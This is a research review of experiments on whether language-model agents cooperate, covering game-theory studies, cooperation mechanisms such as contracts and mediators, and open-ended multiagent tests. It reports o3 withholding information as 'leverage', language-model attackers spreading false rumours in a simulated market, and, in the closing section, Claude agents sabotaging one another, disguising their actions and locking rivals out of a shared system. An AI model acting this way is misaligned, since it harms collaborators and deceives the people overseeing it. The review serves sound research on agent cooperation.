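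| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | Models and fixed strategies | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | Models and fixed strategies | 56.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Models and fixed strategies | 39–40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Fixed strategies only | 71.5% |

The same models scored similarly in games of coordination and strategic depth, so skill at games does not explain the differences in how much they cooperate. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

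These figures depend on the opponents, because a model that reciprocates will cooperate less if it meets more defectors. The nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, facing each one once per game. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 of these strategies, some of which defect a lot, and tit-for-tat would cooperate in just under 80% of rounds against them. A score of 71.5% is therefore close to what a strict reciprocator would get, and Affonso's breakdown by the partner's last move confirms this. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after it defected. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84% and 0.3% of the time, and GPT-5 Nano 2% and 1%.

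The swings between generations are harder to explain away, because the small OpenAI models all faced the same set of opponents, as did Google's Flash models. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50% to 6% in three generations, while Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. A firm that upgrades its agent could therefore change how the agent treats partners without changing its instructions.

### Five models' strategies

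A model's cooperation rate depends on its partner's strategy as well as its own. To isolate the model's strategy, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round, 50 times each. The options were L and R, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they differed from one another in the other situations.

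| Cooperation after | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Only the model defected | 100% | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Both defected | 100% | 42% | 0% | 56% |

GPT-4o played grim trigger. The fifth model, GPT-5, played like Claude except that it cooperated only about half the time after exploiting its partner.

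Claude's strategy recovers quickly from mistakes, but it punishes too little. A partner that always defects against it alternately gets 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. Claude averages 0.5. If the game has any chance of ending, the partner does slightly better by defecting, because the 5 comes first. With a 1% chance of ending after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama were still equilibria.

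Pal and colleagues also raised the chance of the game ending from 1% to 50%. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative, as theory predicts, but Claude and Llama did not change. When cooperation became more costly, GPT-5 moved towards permanent defection, while Claude kept its strategy until the cost equalled the benefit.

### When the model knows which round is last

When players know which round is the last, defecting in that round scores higher than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Pal and colleagues had the five models play one another for exactly ten rounds. Four cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 defected only in the tenth.

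Some newer models also defect when the game is about to end. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, the last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation in itself, but acknowledges that it may just not have reasoned backwards from the end. Claude's opponents had defected in round nine in about a third of games, so tit-for-tat would have cooperated in only about two thirds of the last rounds. Claude therefore seems to have mostly kept reciprocating as if the game would continue.

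The same model can behave differently in another set-up. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20-round games against scripted partners, some generous and some extortionate. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the researchers had described its partner as cooperative, which differs from Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in Affonso's games. A rival that knew which model it was facing could use this to decide when to defect.

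### "Maximize your own number of points"

Pal and colleagues' standard prompt already stated that the final reward was the total number of points. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to almost always defecting. Llama played grim trigger, and GPT-5 played a variant of win-stay lose-shift.

Permanent defection is a poor way to maximise points in a long game, because two copies that always defect get 1 each per round instead of 3. The sentence gave the models no new information about the payoffs, so they probably took it as a hint about how the user wanted them to behave. The instruction "Try to get more points than the other agent" had an even stronger effect, and four models always defected.

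Results from studies that tell a model to maximise its points are not comparable with results from studies that give it no goal. A model that is told to maximise its points and defects in a single-round game has correctly followed its instructions. When researchers give no goal, as in Affonso's main experiments, a cooperative answer may reflect the model's prediction of what a user would approve of. The same instruction can also affect models differently. Cuhel, Za and Panos report in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that identical instructions to be rational moved different model families in opposite directions.

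The instructed condition is more relevant to deployed agents, because an owner will usually give an agent a goal such as getting the lowest price. In that condition, a single sentence removed most of three models' cooperation.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two studies from 2025 concluded that this makes them less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in 100 one-round prisoner's dilemmas each.

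| Models compared | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% | 96% |

Cooperation fell sharply in the OpenAI and Google models but barely changed in the Anthropic model when its reasoning was switched on. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps about a one-round public goods game, and its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. The model wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest. The procedure may therefore have introduced a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

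In a single round, an agent that wants the highest payoff for itself should defect, so less cooperation can mean better play. Li and Shirado's repeated game is more worrying, because groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. But the researchers told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, which gave o1 little reason to cooperate.

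In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. The game did have some added rules, since in each round an agent could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, contributed more when it reasoned more: 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The extra contributions did not make the agents better off. At the high setting, about 30% were still free-riding, and the average payoff was 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

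Later results give little support to a general effect of reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in one-round games whether or not reasoning is switched on. Affonso tested two models with and without reasoning and found little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time in both modes. In de Melo and colleagues' 20-round games, three newer reasoning models cooperated 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 43% to 57% for three older models without reasoning. The newer and older models differ in much besides reasoning, so this comparison cannot isolate its effect. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortioners.

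Some older models tended to cooperate in one-round games, and the studies together suggest that reasoning removed this tendency. In repeated games, where cooperating can benefit a player, reasoning has no consistent effect.

### Partners that choose alike

A model can have a selfish reason to cooperate even in a single round if it expects its partner to make the same choice. Suppose it thinks the partner will match its move with probability s and otherwise do the opposite. With the running payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s and defecting has an expected payoff of s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better if s is above 0.75. If the model instead assumes that the partner reasons the same way with probability s and otherwise defects, the threshold is 0.5. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

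*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave nine models a similarity score. Six of them never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about the welfare of both agents. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all above that.

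This could still be a kind of loyalty to copies of oneself. Cuhel and colleagues tested that explanation against expected correlation in a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own as with a copy that had the same expected match, so their cooperation depended on the expected correlation rather than on identity.

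Cooperation based on expected similarity is easy to abuse. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so a defector could gain by faking a high score.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

A model that defects in a social dilemma may only be protecting its own payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models without that motive. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could send a piece without penalty and keep its own copy, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

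Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that number and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, though the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only answered them, the result was 15%.

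o3 was withholding information, and 39% of its private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though nothing in the game could be bought or sold. The method calls for some caution, because o3-mini did much worse with automated requests (17%) than without them (50%), so the volume of requests may itself have changed how models behaved.

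A small payment largely overcame the reluctance. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent almost tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Simply spelling out the best procedure doubled GPT-5 Mini's output. The agents in each group were copies of one model and shared one goal, so language models can fail to cooperate even without a conflict of interest.

### Do cooperative leanings survive selection?

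Owners will copy agents that earn more, so a cooperative habit lasts only if it is profitable. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a way to test this. A model writes complete strategies, which become programs that people can inspect before use. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied this method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

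Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. The strategies played 1,000-round matches. A simulated population of 12 agents then evolved, with higher-earning types more likely to be copied, until one type remained. The table shows the share of runs in which the aggressive type took over, across the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

| Starting population | Expected by chance | No errors | 10% of moves reversed |
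|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggression in every case, even when most agents started out aggressive. Less aggressive agents lost much of this advantage when there were errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most prone to aggressive takeovers, and GPT-5.4 Mini was among the least.

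This test is weaker evidence for lasting cooperation than it looks. The models wrote aggressive strategies because Zúñiga Bolívar asked for them, so the test shows which strategies win, not which ones a model would choose. In matches of 1,000 rounds, retaliation also reduces the payoff from aggression for almost any player.

The label "aggressive" can also mislead. When the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies, the aggressive ones scored higher, which Zúñiga Bolívar sees as a danger. But Claude's aggressive strategies improved largely because they had become more cooperative. After the rewrite, they scored 2.4 per round against each other, where full cooperation gives 3 and mutual defection gives 1.

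Other tournaments let the models choose each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, pitted models against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and varied the chance that a match would end. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, they found Google's models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative.

In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, the better-earning half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that this design could not distinguish the effect of selection from the model's tendency to write more cooperative or more selfish strategies each time it was asked. A control group without selection would separate the two.

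### Whether a "defection" means anything

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model playing it may be repeating material about the game from its training data. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) holds that such behaviour reflects statistical patterns from training rather than real intentions or goals.

Some results fit this view. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the incentives in a game, yet *More at Stake* (2026) found that it changed how models responded to instructions. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when given a selfish persona than a cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when given the cooperative persona.

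Llama 3.3 70B's behavior varied even more across studies. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% after its partner had defected. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and Liu and colleagues found that copies of it cooperated in every round when they answered without explicit reasoning. The studies used different games and settings, but a fixed tendency to cooperate should not vary this much.

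Neutral labels such as J and F don't fully rule out memorised answers, because the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are also famous. A better check is to change the game so that a memorised answer would be wrong. De Melo and colleagues used a harmony game, which looks like the prisoner's dilemma, but its payoffs make cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often explaining that they were matching a hostile partner. The newer ones cooperated every time, which suggests that they were responding to the actual payoffs. Pal and colleagues gradually changed the cost of cooperation, which tests the same ability, and GPT-5 passed more clearly than Claude.

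Yadav and colleagues' information game does not use well-known payoffs, and automating half of the game helps show whether a model that fails to cooperate is unwilling or unable to do so. None of this proves that a model has a stable goal, but a partner mainly needs to know what the model will do. Cuhel and colleagues used a model's answers in five to ten scenarios to predict its behaviour in new ones. Their predictions explained about half of the variation on average, which suggests that the behaviour is not arbitrary but is still too unpredictable for a partner to rely on.

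These games also give the model a short list of options and their payoffs. An agent working in real software has to detect on its own that its task conflicts with another agent's.

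## Experiments that add rules: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A designer who cannot change how a model behaves can still change the rules of the game it plays. Tewolde and colleagues compared four cooperation mechanisms, using the same models and games for each:

- Repetition: the same agents keep playing and see each other's recent moves.
- Reputation: agents change partners every round and see each new partner's record.
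- Mediation: agents may hand their move to a third party whose plan they know.
- Contracts: agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose a one-round game has an equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and every agent would prefer some other outcome, such as mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can make the preferred outcome an equilibrium too. Repetition and reputation require a high enough δ, and reputation also requires complete histories that include what partners' earlier partners did. The threats that sustain the equilibrium are credible because it is subgame perfect, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its plan at any point, even after one has broken the agreement.

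The proof uses a similar threat for every mechanism. Agents follow the cooperative plan until someone departs from it, and then they all return to the original equilibrium. In a repeated game, this strategy is called grim trigger. With a mediator or contract, the threat applies before anyone has moved. If the agents choose the wrong mediator, or one of them refuses to sign the contract, they all defect.

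The theorem still allows bad equilibria. If all agents defect in every round, ignore the mediator and reject every contract, no agent gains by being the only one to do otherwise.

### How a mediator or contract changes the best choice

In the experiment, a mediator sees how many agents have delegated and plays the same move for all of them. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. The table shows the agent's payoff.

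| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never gives an agent a lower payoff than defecting, and the payoff is 1 higher if the partner also delegates. The agent doesn't have to trust its partner, because the mediator will defect for it if the partner doesn't delegate. But if the partner is certain to defect directly, delegating and defecting both give the agent a payoff of 1, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

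A mediator's plan for when only one agent delegates to it is essential. One sample mediator in the experiment's prompts cooperates no matter how many agents delegate. Delegating to it is the same as cooperating, so a partner can defect and get a payoff of 3 while the delegator gets 0.

Suppose instead the agents sign a contract under which any agent that defects pays its partner 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

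| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

Cooperating now earns 1 more than defecting, whatever the partner does, and any payment above 1 would also make cooperation the better choice. Once both have signed, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. If both then cooperate, neither pays the other.

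### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they counted as two models, one with reasoning and one without. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names. The models played in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions.

The games included the prisoner's dilemma and the three-agent public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. A seller who undercuts a rival's 5 with a 4 therefore earns 6 instead of 5, and repeating this reasoning leads both sellers to choose 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more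 money to a partner. The partner multiplies the money and decides whether to share the returns.

In the repetition and reputation experiments, δ was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. In the mediation and contract experiments, each agent proposed a design, and the agents then voted on which one to use. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The basic reputation record showed a partner's recent games. The extended record also showed the recent games of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.

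| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, extended | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

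Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often. It cooperated about half the time in most games, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. With the mechanisms in place, the models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, so they seem to have cooperated because it raised those payoffs.

The averages don't show the large transfers between models. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. One sample contract in the prompts gives each cooperator 18 points from the other agent and takes 3 points from each defector. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector under this contract would get −18 and its partner 21. Such a contract supports cooperation, but an agent that signs it and then carelessly defects even once loses heavily.

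### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

Some mechanisms make the cooperative equilibrium much easier to find than others do. Tewolde suggests the difference comes from "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision.

Contracts require little of most agents, because one good proposal is enough for the whole group, and after signing it, each agent only has to compare its new payoffs. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good for an agent as keeping its endowment, whatever the others did.

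A mediator also needs only one good proposal, but every agent then has to delegate to it. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still picked its action at random to "stay unpredictable". Such lapses do more damage in larger groups. If each agent independently delegates 80% of the time, everyone delegates 64% of the time in a group of two, but only 51% of the time in a group of three. This probably helps explain why mediation did much worse in the three-agent public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

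In repeated games, each agent has to come up with a cooperative strategy itself and risk cooperating first. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which gave their partners a reason to retaliate.

Reputation requires the most interpretation, because an agent has to decide whether a past defection was exploitation or justified punishment. The experiment gave the agents no shared norm for telling these apart. The guarantee was also weaker for the versions the models played, which used the basic record or a limited history. For these, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that an agent would not want to carry out.

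Agents scored lower with the extended record in all four games, though most of the gap came from the trust game. In principle, the record should have helped them recognise justified punishment. But it was a branching list of matches within matches, and many agents had defected in their first games, so it often contained little good conduct. The models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma with the basic record, their average payoff fell from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9, although a longer future should make cooperation easier.

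These results are a poor guide to reputation systems in general because the experiment covered only two designs. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies self-interested agents that write open-ended messages about one another. In a message, an agent can explain why another defected, which readers would have to infer from a list of moves.

### Selection among six fixed models

Tewolde and colleagues then used replicator dynamics to simulate owners switching to models that earned more. The six models started with equal shares, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps.

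| Mechanism | Average at the start | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, but with one, it removed models that used the mechanism badly. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.24 at the start, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86. In one public goods simulation with contracts, though, Qwen started with the second-best score and finished with the second-worst, because its performance depended on models that selection was removing. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this selection test for reputation, where each agent's payoff depends on a changing set of partners.

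The six models could become more or less common during the simulation, but they could not change their behaviour. The simulation therefore shows which of these models owners would choose, but not what would happen if an owner trained a new agent to exploit the winners. None of the six, for example, imitated a reliable cooperator and defected only when the stakes were unusually high.

This gap matters most for repetition. Earlier training experiments showed that agents learning at the same time often end up defecting even when cooperation is an equilibrium. A well-designed contract is safer once everyone has signed it. Cooperating is then each agent's best choice whatever the others do, so an agent that keeps improving its payoff should learn to cooperate. But it could also learn to refuse fair contracts and hold out for better terms.

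### Similarity scores

A similarity score can also serve as a mechanism for cooperation, since most of the models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cooperated more when the score was higher. The researchers also tested whether the source of the score mattered by telling five of the models that it came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires, decision theory problems, and coin tosses and die rolls.

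The source of the similarity score made little difference. Only the DeepSeek and Gemma models mostly disregarded scores based on coins and dice, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%. In the original test with nine models, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but described it as unavailable. The models were therefore responding largely to the idea of similarity, whether or not they had evidence that their partner would make the same choice.

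The researchers also calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models. One method measured how often the two models gave the same answers. In the other, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own answers, and judged how similar the two models were. The table shows the average payoff when the models then played the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives each model 1 point and mutual cooperation gives each 2.

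| Source of the score | Measured agreement | Models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models answered the exam questions very differently, so their measured similarity scores were low and almost all of them defected. When they judged similarity themselves, they considered each other much more alike and cooperated. A defector could exploit this by writing explanations in a familiar style.

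In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, similarity scores based on moral choices and personality achieved 0.71 to 0.73 of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma, less than repetition (0.77) and mediation (0.83). Similarity also did little to increase cooperation in the three-agent public goods game. The paper ranks these scores second among the tested mechanisms, just above mediation, but it compares their results in the prisoner's dilemma with the other mechanisms' averages over four games.

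### Who enforces the rules

In these experiments, software recorded every move and transferred the points automatically. Outside a simulation, somebody has to find out who defected and collect the payment. The payment has to be larger if some defections go unnoticed. If the enforcer detects only half of them, the payment in the example contract has to be above 2 instead of above 1. The defector must also have enough money to pay and be unable to escape the debt by changing its name.

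Contracts also require something both agents value. Firms can use money, but an agent that acquired its goal by accident might have no use for it.

Deposits can make enforcement simpler. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods whose quality only the seller knew. Sellers misrepresented quality when only their ratings were at stake. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which a buyer could win by paying a small fee to prove the claim false. For example, if a good item costs 6 to make, a bad one costs 2, and both sell at the same price, a seller gains 4 by lying. A deposit above 4 removes that gain if buyers always challenge false claims, but it must be above 8 if they challenge only half of them.

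The danger with mediation is that somebody captures the mediator. Suppose it secretly works for one of the two agents. If both delegate to it, it can defect for that agent and cooperate for the other, which gives them payoffs of 3 and 0 respectively. The victim would have gotten 1 by defecting directly.

An agent may not need to trust the mediator completely. Suppose the agent's partner delegates, and let c be the chance that the mediator secretly works for the partner. Delegating has an expected payoff of 2(1 − c), while defecting directly gives 1, so the agent should delegate if c is at most 1/2. If being exploited gives the agent −10 instead of 0, the expected payoff from delegating is 2(1 − c) − 10c, and c must be at most about 8%. A mediator that serves thousands of agents is also an attractive target, because whoever takes control of it can exploit them all.

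### Attackers in a market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mechanisms against agents that were trying to do harm. Ng and Shen simulated a market of 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen gradually added 16 agents programmed to always defect.

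| Rules in addition to free communication | Total payoff per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 1,352 |
| A regulator issues automatic fines | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Victims file complaints | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

Mediation did best in this market. Contracts had the highest average in the four dilemmas, but here they did worse than no added rules. Agents broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty worth twice as much as one traded unit. Each contract also took several steps to propose, sign and carry out, and agents rejected many or let them expire. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with no added rules. Contracts may therefore work well for a single decision but be too cumbersome for everyday trade.

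Letting agents choose their trading partners was the second most effective rule. Ng and Shen also cite an earlier experiment with a system called RepuNet, in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85% when agents could cut ties with defectors. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* points out that RepuNet relied on including some altruistic agents from the start.

Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with language models instead of simple defectors, revising the attackers' instructions over six versions. The most harmful version combined tempting fake offers with rumours that were hard to disprove. An attacker would mention a real trade and then say that the victim's partner was giving somebody else better terms. This version reduced honest agents' payoffs by 13.3%, to 1,350, but the market kept working.

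Two limitations make that result tentative. Ng and Shen ran each condition once, and the first version of the attack raised honest agents' payoffs by 14%, so chance may account for much of the difference between runs. The simulation also ran the mediator, so the attackers could not capture it.

### Agents with unequal power

Both players in the prisoner's dilemma need each other equally. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied pairs in which one agent could manage without the other. Each agent had to cross a small board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. The agents held different colours and could promise to use their own chips for some of each other's moves, but they could break those promises. They scored points for finishing and for the chips they had left.

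On the unequal boards, one agent could finish with its own chips and the other needed help. Without contracts, none of the six models found a deal on any of these boards that left both agents better off than playing alone. When software enforced contracts about specific squares, the weaker agent's score rose by 68%, but the stronger agent's score did not change significantly. A strong agent can therefore have little reason to sign a contract that protects a weak one.

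Contracts that transferred points could have compensated the stronger agent for its help, but their terms were often lopsided. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one agent received any points from the other.

Contracts also worked better when software could execute them. On boards where both agents needed help, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with an executable one, and 46% with one in ordinary language that another model interpreted. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually not quite enough for both agents to finish. But agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer extra trades, often because they thought their contract already covered everything.

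### Situations that a contract cannot tell apart

Even a perfectly enforced contract can depend only on what its enforcer can observe. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose agents build software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but if nobody can measure their effort, each may do the minimum.

Huang and colleagues prove that self-interested agents must lose some welfare when a mechanism treats different situations alike and, in some of them, the best outcome is not an equilibrium. The loss follows almost directly from that assumption, so the important question is how often real contracts fail to distinguish between such situations. The result doesn't apply if contracts can cover every relevant situation, or if they can impose unlimited payments that depend on the right outcome.

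Huang and colleagues' remedy is to build prosocial agents, which care about others. Each agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times everyone's combined payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the combined payoff by 1, so it cooperates when λ is above 1. In their experiments with language models managing a shared resource, prosocial agents earned more and preserved the resource better than selfish ones under every type of contract. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can verify their partners' values. An open market would therefore need a reliable way to certify agents' values, and someone would also have to enforce honesty about those values.

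### Mechanism cards

AI companies publish model cards, which describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it falls short. Tewolde proposes similar cards for cooperation mechanisms. A mechanism card would list the infrastructure the mechanism needs, its mathematical guarantees and their assumptions, the exact version researchers tested, and the test results, including any safety failures.

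For example, a card for the mediator in Ng and Shen's market would list both the 13.3% loss and that attackers could not tamper with the mediator. A card for contracts would show whether they had worked in single decisions or in continuous trade. Tewolde also wants evaluations to record who gains and who loses. Tewolde's group is now testing whether cooperation lasts when some agents are much stronger than others, and whether the mechanisms can support useful cooperation without making collusion easier.

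## Open-ended experiments: incompatible tasks and rival businesses

In most experiments so far, researchers told the agents which moves they could make and the payoff for each. An agent at work is not given this information. It may not detect that another agent is affecting its task, and once it does, it has to guess the other's goal and work out a response. Several experiments from 2026 recreate these conditions by giving language models a task, software tools and either hours of working time or a long simulated period. These experiments can show whether agents recognise a conflict of interest on their own and what kinds of defection they invent. But because nobody knows the exact payoffs, it is harder to tell a selfish choice from a mistake.

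### Three agents rewriting one program

The clearest case comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

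With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, became more aggressive as the conflict went on, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. No agent had started out hostile; each was following an instruction that the others could not see. In a matrix game, they would have learned this from the payoffs.

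Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shuts the others out of the system |
| Passivity | All but one agent stop taking part |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a way to end the conflict |
| Unsettled | The conflict continues to the end of the episode |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

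Agents that made peace typically worked out that their instructions conflicted, explained this to the others in shared files, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. Some apologised, and one Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. Asking a person was sensible because the agents could not know which language the program's owner would prefer.

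However, the truce rate describes only how an episode ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent shut out the others, then undid this and agreed to a truce. On a real system, the lockout might already have caused damage by then. Anthropic concludes that a model's skill at carrying out tasks does not determine how willing it is to cooperate, and that more skilled models can use force sooner.

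The reversals are still surprising given the theory, because an agent that cares only about its own task has no reason to let its rivals back in once it has removed them. These models evidently gave weight to something besides the task. One Mythos Preview agent worried about harming "real colleagues" while considering whether to cut off the others' access.

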